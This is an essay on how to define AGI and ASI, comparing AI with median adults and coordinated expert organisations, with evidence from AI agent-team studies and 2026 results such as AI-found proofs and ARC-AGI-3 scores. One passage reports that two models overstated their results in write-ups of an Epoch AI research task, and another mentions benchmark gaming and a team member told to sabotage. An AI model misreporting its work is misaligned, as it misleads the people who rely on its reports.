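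Access to tools can raise the human baseline. For one set of AI research tasks in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the human participants had eight hours to get the best score they could. They could also use AI tools, so their scores may overstate what people can do alone. Morris and colleagues leave open whether to allow such tools and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. When testing whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, it is probably most useful to compare it with a person driving a modern car with its safety features on.

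AI tools cause a bigger problem for the median of all adults. An adult who can't program can now paste the question into a chatbot and hand in its answer. The median adult's programming score then rises from near zero to roughly the chatbot's score, so the test compares a new AI with an older one. Genewein and colleagues limit the humans in their ASI comparison to 2010 technology but set no such limit for AGI. Without one, the median of "today's humans" rises whenever a better chatbot comes out.

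### Skilled tasks and everyday tasks

Imagine a list of 100 cognitive tasks. Forty are everyday tasks that every adult can do to some extent, such as following a conversation. The other 60 are specialised. For each of these, 2% of adults have the skill and everyone else scores zero. The table shows the number of tasks on which different systems, and the average adult, would score at or above the median.

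| | Median of all adults | Median of skilled adults |
|---|---|---|
| An AI at the everyday median and a beginner at all specialised tasks | 100 | 40 |
| An AI as good as the median specialist but hopeless at everyday tasks | 60 | 60 |
| A system that can't do anything | 60 | 0 |
| The average adult | About 80 | About 21 |

The third row is absurd because a system that returns a blank page ties with the median adult on all 60 specialised tasks, and so counts as AGI if "most" means more than half. Evaluators could prevent this by leaving out tasks on which the median is zero, or by requiring a system to at least match the median on 90 of the 100 tasks. Under the 90-task rule, the beginner counts as AGI by the median of all adults, but no one in the table does by the median of skilled adults.

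The median of skilled adults is more useful for predicting what AI will do to jobs, because an employer who needs a programmer hires someone who can program. It describes a single human poorly, since the average adult meets it on only about a fifth of the list. The median of all adults better fits the idea of an AI as capable as a person, provided that "most" means nearly all and the test leaves out skills that most people don't have.

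Taking the median over all adults, rather than only those who have the skill, makes AGI much easier to reach on skilled tasks, because a beginner's ability is enough. On everyday tasks, the two medians are almost the same because nearly everyone has the skill. Everyday tasks are also the simplest way to show that a system isn't AGI. Morris and colleagues write that evaluators only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. An AI that couldn't follow a conversation would be below both medians on that task, however well it could program.

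## What a coordinated expert group can do that its best member cannot

An expert organisation is a higher bar for ASI than the best individual only on tasks where a group can do more than its best member. Genewein and colleagues let the organisation use a team of any size, including one person, so their bar is never lower than the individual one. How much higher it is depends on where the group's advantage comes from.

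| Source of advantage | Example | Gain over the best member |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best member | Sending the strongest player to a chess match | None |
| Pooling errors | Averaging many estimates of a cost | Real, but limited by the mistakes that everyone shares |
| Dividing labour | Checking a million lines of code | Up to the number of people, if the work splits perfectly |
| Combining specialities | Designing an aircraft | The group can do work that no member could do alone |

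### Finding the best member

A larger organisation has a better champion, but only slightly. If people's scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N people will score roughly:

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for AI agents, but it applies equally to people. The best of 100 people is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it, so choosing from a hundred times as many people adds only about 1.4 standard deviations. The formula gives slightly higher numbers because it is accurate only for very large groups.

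A group also has to recognise its best member or idea. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then widely considered the world's best chess player, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team chose each move by vote. Four strong young players recommended moves, and volunteers debated them on a forum. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a record of the team's analysis so that people didn't repeat each other's work. Grandmasters much stronger than Krush began to contribute ideas to it.

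Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said that no other game had taken him so much effort. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an internet crowd, so the organisers of the 1999 game added the analysts to prevent another rout. Better coordination probably made the crowd much stronger. Later computer analysis proved that the position was still a draw after move 50. On move 54, one analyst recommended a move that would have kept the draw, but the crowd followed Krush, as it had for most of the game, and chose a losing move.

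Kasparov's game against the World Team is weak evidence that one expert beats a coordinated crowd, because Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players and the World Team used chess computers. It's even weaker evidence about whether a group can beat its best member, since Kasparov wasn't on the team. The organisation in the Google DeepMind definition can recruit anyone in the world, so it would have put Kasparov in charge.

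Smaller groups are often good at deferring to a known expert. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychological studies in which human teams reliably performed as well as their best member once they knew who it was. Teams that didn't know usually did better than their average member but not their best one. An organisation with ten years to learn who is good at what should at least be able to match its best member.

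### Small groups that beat their best member

Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, tested whether working together adds anything beyond this. They gave people a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each turn, the solvers proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, then made a guess about the code. For example, a solver who asks for A + B and gets B knows that A is zero.

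Laughlin and colleagues compared each group with the best of the same number of people working alone. If three people alone needed 9, 11 and 14 turns, a group of three would have to finish in fewer than 9 to do better. Groups of three, four and five did better than the best individual. Pairs did only as well as two separate people, according to Scientific American, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals on puzzles in which letters stand for digits.

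These experiments are good evidence that a group can beat its best member on some kinds of problem. In a code-breaking puzzle, for example, someone who spots a mistake can prove it to the others, so the group tends to keep good ideas and drop bad ones. But the benefit stopped growing at three people, so it can't justify a bar of 10,000.

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) studied instead whether groups that are good at one task tend to be good at others, as individuals do. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of their two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. A single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, explained 43% of the variation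 in the groups' scores, about as much as general intelligence explains for individuals.

A group's collective intelligence correlated at 0.52 with its checkers result. The correlation was only 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the smartest member's intelligence, and neither was statistically significant. Groups tended to have higher collective intelligence if their members were good at reading emotions and shared speaking turns fairly equally.

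Later research has challenged this. *Smart groups of smart people*, by Bates and Gupta, describes three studies with 312 people in which individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences in group performance. LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) questions whether the factor exists in groups that work online.

Woolley and colleagues didn't test whether groups beat their best member, but their dispute with Bates and Gupta affects what a "well-coordinated" organisation would look like. If Bates and Gupta are right, hiring the cleverest experts achieves most of what is possible. But if Woolley and colleagues are right, the experts also have to work well together, so a real company full of brilliant people could fall well short of the imagined organisation.

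### Pooling errors

In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest at a country fair to guess the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but their median was within 0.8% of the true weight, as Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) recount in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low. If N people make an estimate independently, the typical error of their average is:

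√(b² + σ²/N)

Here σ measures how much the individual estimates vary, and b is the error that everyone shares, perhaps because they all relied on the same wrong figure. Suppose experts estimate the cost of a bridge, with a σ of 20% and a b of 5%. One expert's typical error is 20.6%. Averaging the estimates of 100 experts reduces it to 5.4%, and adding another 9,900 experts reduces it only to 5.0%.

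Majority voting can become less accurate as a group grows. A panel might vote on yes-or-no questions, four-fifths of which are ordinary, with each member having a 90% chance of getting them right. The rest are misleading, and each member has only a 40% chance. A single member gets 80% of all the questions right, and a panel of five gets 86%. A panel of 10,000 gets 80% again, because it is almost certain to get every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong. An organisation that could choose its team size would use five people for this task, so an ASI would have to do better than a panel of five.

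### Ten thousand experts for ten years

On tasks that divide well, an organisation can set a far higher bar than an individual. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 expert-years. To do the same work ten times faster, an ASI would have to finish in one year, which would take the equivalent of 100,000 experts if the work divides perfectly.

Work rarely divides perfectly. People wait for each other, duplicate each other's work and sit in meetings. Ten thousand people can form about 50 million pairs, so they can't all keep each other informed. A simple model of these losses assumes that N people do as much as N^β people would if nothing were lost. With β = 1 there are no losses, and with β = 0.5 effective labour grows only as the square root of headcount. Nobody has established the right value for large organisations, so the numbers below are only illustrative. They assume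 each AI copy is as good as one expert and works at human speed.

| β | 10,000 experts count as | Copies needed if they have the same losses | Copies needed if they have no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | About 215,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the 10,000 experts do the work of only 100, so in ten years they complete 1,000 expert-years of work. To match that in one year, the AI must do the work of 1,000 experts, which takes a million copies if they coordinate as badly as people do, or 1,000 if they coordinate perfectly.

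Requiring the organisation to be "well-coordinated" therefore raises the bar for ASI. If real organisations followed the square-root rule and the imagined one had no coordination losses, an imagined organisation of 10,000 people would do a hundred times as much work as a real one of the same size. An AI could then outperform every real company of 10,000 people and still be far from an ASI.

The ideal organisation also avoids making its teams too large. In a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) found that large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams more often disrupted a field with new ones. Part of the reason may be that people form large teams for projects whose goal is already clear. Still, if a problem needs a new idea, the best way to use 10,000 experts might be to split them into 2,000 separate teams of five.

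Extra workers can't speed up steps that have to happen in order. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply a rule from computing called Amdahl's law to teams of AI agents:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that can happen in parallel, and s is the number of workers. If p is 95%, the speedup can never exceed 20, and if p is 50%, it can never exceed 2. For an AI to finish the organisation's ten-year project in one year just by running more copies, more than 90% of the work would have to be parallel. Otherwise, each copy would also have to think faster than a person.

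### Combining specialities

Designing an aircraft requires knowledge of aerodynamics, engines, materials, software and safety law. A brilliant aerodynamicist could not do it alone, and neither could a thousand aerodynamicists until some of them learned the other subjects.

Psychologists study a small version of this problem with a task in which a team ranks four candidates in a student election. Pappu and colleagues also gave this task to AI teams. The information every member receives leads to the wrong ranking, but each member also has private information about one candidate. The team can find the best candidate only if its members share their private information.

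A single AI system may be able to match a group's breadth of expertise more easily than its other advantages, because it can know many subjects at once. A system with expert knowledge of every field that matters to an aircraft wouldn't need a meeting between departments to combine that knowledge. But a system that only matches the median adult has no such expertise to combine.

### When the members are copies

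To show how groups of AGI systems could become an ASI, Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of copies of a human-level AGI, each running orders of magnitude faster with more computing power. They write that it "seems hard to argue" that this wouldn't be a step from AGI to ASI.

Besides copying and the direct sharing of experience, such a group would have an advantage in bandwidth, the amount of information a system can take in and send out. No human manager can read a one-page report from each of 10,000 employees every day. A company in which each manager supervises ten people needs four layers of management above 10,000 workers, and some detail is lost at every layer. Language models can already read several books in seconds. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee.

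Copying also makes it more valuable to find the best member. A company can assign its best engineer to only one job at a time, but a group of AI systems can consist mostly of copies of its best member.

Sharing experience has limits, however. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make good ones. A copy that reads a record of a negotiation can see which offers the other side accepted, but not how the other side would have responded to different offers.

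A more serious doubt is whether identical copies can achieve what a varied group can. Genewein and colleagues think human groups benefit mainly from working in parallel and from having different specialists. Copies are very good at working in parallel, but they consider it an open question how much more a group of identical language models can gain. They add that specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial. Telling one copy that it is a lawyer and another that it is an accountant gives neither any new knowledge.

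### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Wang and colleagues partly answered this question by giving copies of a mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B, twelve long tasks, including proving theorems, speeding up software for graphics chips and finding a way to attack a web browser. Each copy had 12 hours and could use a program that scored its attempts. In the main experiments, team members could read and post on a shared forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

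On one machine learning task, the average team of ten copies scored 79.0, while the best of ten copies working alone scored 69.1. Laughlin and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with people. Teams of copies scored higher on eight of the twelve tasks, so a team of identical copies can outperform its best member, at least when a program can score each attempt for them.

Larger teams were not always better. Wang and colleagues also compared single teams of 100 with ten separate teams of ten on four tasks. The ten smaller teams did better on all four, by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 scored lower than the best of 100 copies working alone.

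The formula for the best of N helps explain why. On the machine learning task, individual copies had an average score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of 100 should score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 82. Teams of ten had an average of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 1.54 standard deviations above average, or 92. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it can't benefit from a lucky one among several. The ten teams' actual advantage over the 100 separate copies was 17%, somewhat more than the 13% the formula predicts.

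Teams in which one agent assigned the work did worse than teams without a manager. This weakens the case for an AI chief executive, though a manager might be more useful for a company of 10,000 than for a team of ten.

Copies gain much less when nothing can score their answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 fairly small models in teams of up to 30. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time when it had to answer before explaining its reasoning. At least one of 30 copies was right on 54% of the problems, but voting gained almost nothing over a single copy. Like Kasparov's opponents on move 54, the team had trouble choosing the right answer even when a member had found it.

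Averaging didn't help much either. Fortuna and Bertalanič also asked copies of a model for rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Shared errors accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. Galton's crowd did well because people made different mistakes. Larger models would make fewer mistakes, but their copies would probably still share many of them.

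In an earlier paper, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) convert a group of similar agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers. If ρ is 0.8, 30 agents count as 1.24 independent agents, and a million count as 1.25. In the experiments, 30 copies of a small model that debated each other counted as only 1.2 to 1.8. Agreement isn't a fault if all the copies are right, but the thirtieth copy adds almost no new evidence. Of the changes tested, only mixing different models avoided a fixed ceiling.

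Pappu and colleagues had mixed teams of four models discuss difficult exam questions for four rounds and then vote. The teams scored 6% to 41% below their best member, even when they knew which model was the expert on each question, and larger teams did worse. The other members tended to propose a compromise between the expert's view and their own. Pappu and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable may have caused this tendency, which also helped the teams resist a member told to sabotage them. Human teams do defer to known experts, so better training might fix the problem.

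On some tasks, even a good team does worse than one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving both the same computing budget. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 35% on average and the best kind of team scored 63%, because different agents could research the news, a company's official filings and its operations at the same time. In a planning task based on the game *Minecraft*, a single agent scored 57%, and the four kinds of team scored between 17% and 35%.

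To build a wall in the game, for instance, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, then used much of its budget on messages. Across all six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

The fixed budget makes this a harsh test of teams. The owner of an ASI could add copies without taking computing power from the existing ones, and Kim and colleagues used models from 2025. But more computing power wouldn't make a three-step job easier to divide. Mieczkowski and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave teams of up to five agents 20 small programming jobs. Teams typically finished about 2.2 times as fast as one agent when 18 of the jobs were independent, but extra agents hardly helped when 16 of them depended on each other.

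Other research also suggests bigger teams can do worse. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), a team of three agents with a shared memory outperformed a team of five on research tasks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed. Researchers have blamed this on duplicated output, too little diversity and coordination overhead. None of these experiments involved anything like 10,000 agents working for years, so they are better evidence about which tasks suit teams than about how large a team can usefully become.

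### Which tasks many median-level systems could win

Suppose a developer has a system at the median level of all adults on every task, and runs a million copies at ten times human speed. In one year, the copies do ten million person-years of work, 100 times as much as 10,000 experts do in ten years. Whether they beat the experts depends on the task:

| Task | Could the copies win? | Why |
|---|---|---|
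| Search millions of satellite photos for a missing ship | Probably | The photos are separate, and it's easy to check a possible sighting |
| Type up the handwritten records in a national archive | Perhaps | The pages are separate, but old handwriting needs some expertise |
| Estimate the cost of a new kind of bridge | Probably not | The copies lack specialist knowledge and share the same errors |
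| Beat the world chess champion without a chess program | No | Weak players can't reliably recognise the best move |
| Design a passenger aircraft | Only if they can learn engineering | The work divides well, but most of the parts need an expert |

The archive is a borderline case because quality matters as well as quantity. Suppose each copy misreads 2% of the words, and half of these errors occur because every copy confuses the same two old letter shapes. Having several copies vote on each word could remove most of the other errors, but about 1% of the words would still be wrong however many copies voted. If specialists in old handwriting would get only 0.1% wrong, the copies would finish first but produce a worse result.

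Whether copies of a median-level system could design an aircraft depends on whether the system can learn. Many adults of average ability could become competent in some branch of engineering after years of study. At ten times human speed, eight years of study would take less than ten months, and the developer could then copy each trained specialist thousands of times. These copies would be above the median in engineering, although the system started there. If the system could learn most skilled work this way, the route from AGI to ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe would be much more plausible. The route isn't plausible for a system that stays at the median of all adults, because an ASI has to outperform expert organisations on virtually all tasks, not only on those where a large volume of work is enough.

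Learning might not be enough to solve problems that depend on exceptional talent. A million competent physicists could check every calculation in their field and still miss an idea that one unusually gifted person would find. The organisation can recruit that person from anywhere in the world.

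## Today's AI held against both yardsticks

In late 2026, AI systems found mathematical ideas that specialists had missed for more than forty years, but nobody had shown that any AI matched ordinary people on nearly all everyday tasks. The names AGI and ASI suggest the opposite order, in which AI first roughly matches a typical person and only later outperforms whole groups of experts.

### Two problems that mathematicians had not solved

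The determinant and the permanent both turn a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row:

- determinant = ad − bc
- permanent = ad + bc

In a larger table, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of products that take one number from every row and every column. The only difference is that the determinant subtracts half of the products. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. A standard shortcut finds the determinant with a few thousand multiplications, but the work for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows, even with the best known method, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so that any method using only additions and multiplications takes a number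 of steps that eventually outgrows n², n³ and every other fixed power of n, the number of rows. Mathematicians call this conjecture VP ≠ VNP.

They had made little progress on it. The best general results dated from 1973 and 1983, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Nobody had ruled out a method that took only about n² log n steps for a table with n rows, barely more than it takes to read the table.

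On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, produced by an internal research version of its model Claude. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude also wrote the 70-page paper and translated the proof into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published its own proof, also with a Lean version, less than four hours later. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

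On 4 December OpenAI followed with a result in topology, the mathematics of shapes. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if their points can be matched continuously in both directions, and a match is smooth if it also has no kinks. In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that any four-dimensional space with certain basic properties of a sphere has a continuous match with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that there is always a smooth match too. According to 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), mathematicians tried for decades to build a counterexample, known as an exotic sphere, but no attempt won acceptance.

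An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding an exotic four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers a single exotic sphere, while the six papers OpenAI released with it argue that there are infinitely many.

The papers reach the result by two routes, one of which uses "lasagna modules", a tool that the mathematician Kim Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was excited to see the research programme succeed. The Lean proof follows the other route, so Morrison invited readers to use their own AI systems to check the lasagna-module route.

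### How far the proofs meet the ASI bar

In both cases, an AI outperformed a real research field on a single problem. The specialists had decades, knew their subject well, and success would have made them famous. But Genewein and colleagues' ASI has to outperform a far stronger group of experts than either field. If 200 specialists had each spent a tenth of their time on VP versus VNP since 1979, they would have done about 940 person-years of work, less than a hundredth of what 10,000 experts do in ten years. Real specialists also compete with each other and have students to teach.

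The AI systems could also build on the specialists' earlier work. Morrison, Walker and Wedrich published one of the papers on lasagna modules in 2022, and OpenAI's model used their idea to finish what they had started. The result shows that an AI drawing on decades of human research can beat the human researchers alone, which is a slightly unfair comparison. This advantage matters less for VP ≠ VNP if Gur is right about how far the proof went beyond earlier techniques.

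A famous proof doesn't show how often a system succeeds. If a company's AI attempts 1,000 open problems and solves ten, the public hears about the ten and may never learn of the other 990. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Mathematics can tolerate a low success rate because Lean rejects bad proofs with little effort, but a hospital can't treat a patient a hundred times and keep the best result. The definition of ASI requires a system to beat the experts reliably, and neither proof is evidence of that.

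Two results in mathematics are also weak evidence about the range of AI's abilities. Genewein and colleagues list other recent achievements, such as translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. But a computer can check most of this work too, by running tests. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise expects the newest models to do best where answers are easy to verify. Nobody can try thousands of versions of a drug trial or a treaty negotiation and score each one.

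### New games

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but it did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. In one of the games, no leading model had got past the first level.

Part of the trouble was the test's set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With those changes, the model also finished all six levels of that game.

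GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results under two set-ups:

| Set-up | What the model keeps as it plays | Best score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider adapter | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when the history gets long | 99.9% | $18,817 |

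On 96% of the levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. This is one of the few 2026 results that compare an AI directly with a median human, although ARC Prize's test participants were not a representative sample of adults.

The higher score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move in a game. The lower score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, since they all use the standard set-up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, scored 100% with the adapter.

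The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of general intelligence, the ability to reason about and adapt to something new. It doesn't test whether a system can write a clear letter or remember a colleague's name. Still, many people considered adapting to new situations a serious weakness of AI. Leading models had scored only about 1% on ARC-AGI-3 six months earlier, according to the consulting firm Forrester's article *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

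### Office work, research and robots

Astra is less dependable at ordinary computer work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using software, it scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Ten 40-minute tasks take nearly seven hours, about a working day. If Astra had an independent 72.6% chance of completing each task, it would complete all ten about 4% of the time (0.726^10). An office worker with a 90% chance at each task would do so about 35% of the time.

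AGI Society reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, both tests of AI agents. Astra's results are uneven, but we can't tell from them whether it is above or below the median worker without human scores on the same tests, because a test might be so hard that most workers would score 20%.

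GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from a wide range of occupations, would be more informative. OpenAI did not publish a GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026), so it is unclear whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in the company's charter.

In spring 2026, METR estimated that the Mythos preview could complete software tasks that take an expert 3 hours and 6 minutes, with 80% reliability. That time would have to double nearly 13 times to reach the 20,000 or so hours that one expert works in ten years full time. The organisation that Genewein and colleagues use as a yardstick has at least 10,000 such experts.

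AI solved a 47-year-old problem in the same year that it struggled with tasks of more than a few hours. These results are compatible because METR's measure depends on how often a single attempt succeeds, whereas a company looking for a proof can make as many attempts as it can afford. A computer can also check a long proof one step at a time, so an early mistake doesn't have to ruin the work that follows.

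Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested something closer to open-ended work in October 2026. They asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and that neither model had seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

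The median adult has never trained an AI and would presumably score zero, so even 2% beats the median human. But a score of 15% is far below what a small group of specialists managed, which illustrates how wide the gap between the two yardsticks is.

Some definitions of AGI also include physical skill. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Comparing it with the median human would require measuring how often people succeed when they steer the same robot. The result also falls well short of what Metaculus's harder question requires, which is for an AI to assemble a complicated model car with a real robot.

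### The claims that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI introduced Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide for themselves. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't worked out that way.

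Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence. Huang had made a similar claim in March, using a definition based on a billion-dollar company, according to Fortune (2026). That definition is at least testable, but it shares a flaw with the $100 billion threshold in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, because a company's value also depends on luck and competition.

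*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) also says in its headline that the market "doesn't care". This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that an announcement of AGI would change little by itself, although investors may not have believed Huang.

AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web writes that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it describes that definition as "systems generally smarter than humans", which is not the charter's wording.

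AGI Society then compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These included Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, in which it has to do the jobs people do. For the Imitation Game, AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It concluded that Astra's results covered several proposed parts of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others.

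The comparison also raises the problem of what counts as one system. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what other systems can do. The same caution applies to 2026 as a whole, because internal models found the proofs, Astra beat the median player at ARC-AGI-3, and a later version of Astra steered the robot. No one has published results for a single system on all of these tasks.

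Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester reports that he said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the statement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Huang's post did lack both evidence and definitions. Marcus prefers a set of ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose at the end of 2024. They consider success at eight of the tasks strong evidence of generality. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any.

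Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. One requires writing books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. The objection is convincing if AGI means matching a median human, since almost nobody could write such a book, but less so if it means matching the best human experts. Forrester also notes that Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI*, whose standard is a well-educated adult, before turning to the harder list.

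People had similar arguments before Astra existed. In February 2026 a comment in the journal *Nature* argued that human-level intelligence was already here. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to such claims by arguing that strong performance on benchmarks, which developers can often game, isn't the same as real-world flexibility, and that this flexibility has always been central to the idea of AGI. This is a fair criticism of high scores on published tests. It doesn't apply to the proof of VP ≠ VNP, because no developer could have trained a model on an answer that nobody had, though a system can be very good at proofs without being flexible.

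Some researchers think AGI arrived long ago. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He reasons that a user can ask a language model to do almost anything that can be put into words. Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. He means this as a criticism, but an AI that could do everything he does at a computer would be far above the median human.

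### Which definitions make the claim true

The table applies several definitions to GPT-6 Astra as it was in September 2026.

| Definition | Was Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | They already counted the language models of 2023 |
| Forrester | Yes, barely | Astra learned new games and wrote its own software tools |
| Median of all adults on more than half of cognitive tasks | Probably | Most adults lack most specialised skills, so their median is low |
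| Median of all adults on nearly all cognitive tasks | Unknown | Nobody had tested Astra and a representative sample on a full list of tasks |
| Median of skilled adults on nearly all cognitive tasks | Unknown, but doubtful | Its results on computer work were uneven |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Probably not | Astra didn't keep what it learned after each game |
| Marcus and Brundage, eight of ten tasks | No | Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any |
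| OpenAI's charter | Unknown | OpenAI published no GDPval result, and the charter doesn't specify how to measure "most" |
| Huang's post | Untestable | He gave no definition |

Forrester's definition has the advantage of predating Astra by a year, as the firm published it in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building tools. Forrester expects AGI to arrive in four stages and places Astra only in the first, "competent" stage, in which the software still works under close supervision. This first stage is a much lower bar than OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

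Astra's result under *A Definition of AGI* depends largely on memory. Its learning "dies with the run", as Forrester puts it, so it would earn no points for long-term memory storage and could score at most 90 out of 100. Brockman would probably disagree with this scoring, because he thinks it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in the model or in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. By that standard, a well-designed scratchpad could have made Astra an AGI without any change to the model.

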